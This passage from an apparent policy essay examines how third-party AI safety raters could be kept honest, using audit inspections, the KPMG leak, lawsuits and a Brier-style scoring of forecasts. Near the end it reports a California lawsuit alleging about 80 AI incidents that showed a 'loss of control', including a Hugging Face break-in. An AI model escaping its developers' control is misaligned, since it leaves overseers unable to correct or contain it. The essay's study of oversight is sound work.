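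In 2023 the PCAOB's inspections found that about 46% of the audits it examined lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, though it deliberately picks risky ones. The inspections probably also improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in America and found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a company might fail or had weak financial controls than auditors in countries that kept its inspectors out.

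An inspector of this kind would catch a safety rater that had taken Larkfield's word for its monitoring, since the rater's file would contain no logs. This also partly answers Weil's objection to public oversight, because reading a file takes less expertise than repeating the assessment. The inspector would be much less useful if the rater had examined the logs but judged them badly.

Inspection plans can also leak. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the accounting firm KPMG, with help from current and former PCAOB employees, obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to examine and reviewed those files in advance. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle this and other charges. In a field of a few hundred people, inspectors and raters would know each other even better than inspectors and auditors do.

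Repeating the assessment, as the engineers did in Gujarat, is the most direct test of whether a rater reported what it found. Suppose a rater would gain $2 million by being lenient, one assessment in five is repeated by a second team, and that team exposes leniency half the time. The rater then has a 10% chance of exposure, so the penalty must exceed $20 million to deter leniency. A small non-profit could not pay that much, so the penalty might have to be the loss of its licence. The second team would need separate funding and the freedom to choose its own evidence, or it would repeat the first team's omissions.

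### Lawsuits and track records

Legal liability gives a rater something to lose even when nobody inspects it. France's highest court held the ship certifier RINA liable for the *Erika* oil spill, and in 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US government and several states over its mortgage ratings. But that settlement came years after the securities had failed. A safety rater with $71 million could not pay for even a thousandth of the damage from a $100 billion accident, so it would have no more to lose from a lawsuit over a catastrophe than from one over a moderate accident.

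Liability can also make grades too harsh. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang (2015) found that credit rating agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings after Dodd-Frank increased the agencies' exposure to lawsuits. The agencies also issued more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. A safety rater that feared lawsuits from victims might give nearly every developer a D, which would protect the rater but leave a bank unable to tell Larkfield from a careful competitor. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. A rater that ignored missing logs should lose that protection.

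A published track record would help lenders choose among honest raters. Each rater could forecast the chance that a developer will have a specified incident within a year, and an outside body could score the forecasts by

score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the incident happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose two of ten developers have an incident. A rater who gave every developer a 20% chance scores 0.16. One who gave those two developers 60% and the others 10% scores 0.04. The first rater got the total right but couldn't say which developers were in danger.

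Someone other than the developer has to establish the outcomes, or a rater could look accurate because its clients hid their incidents. Courts may supply some of the evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A judge may reject many of these allegations. But if the case makes OpenAI's records public, anyone will be able to compare them with what its outside assessors reported.
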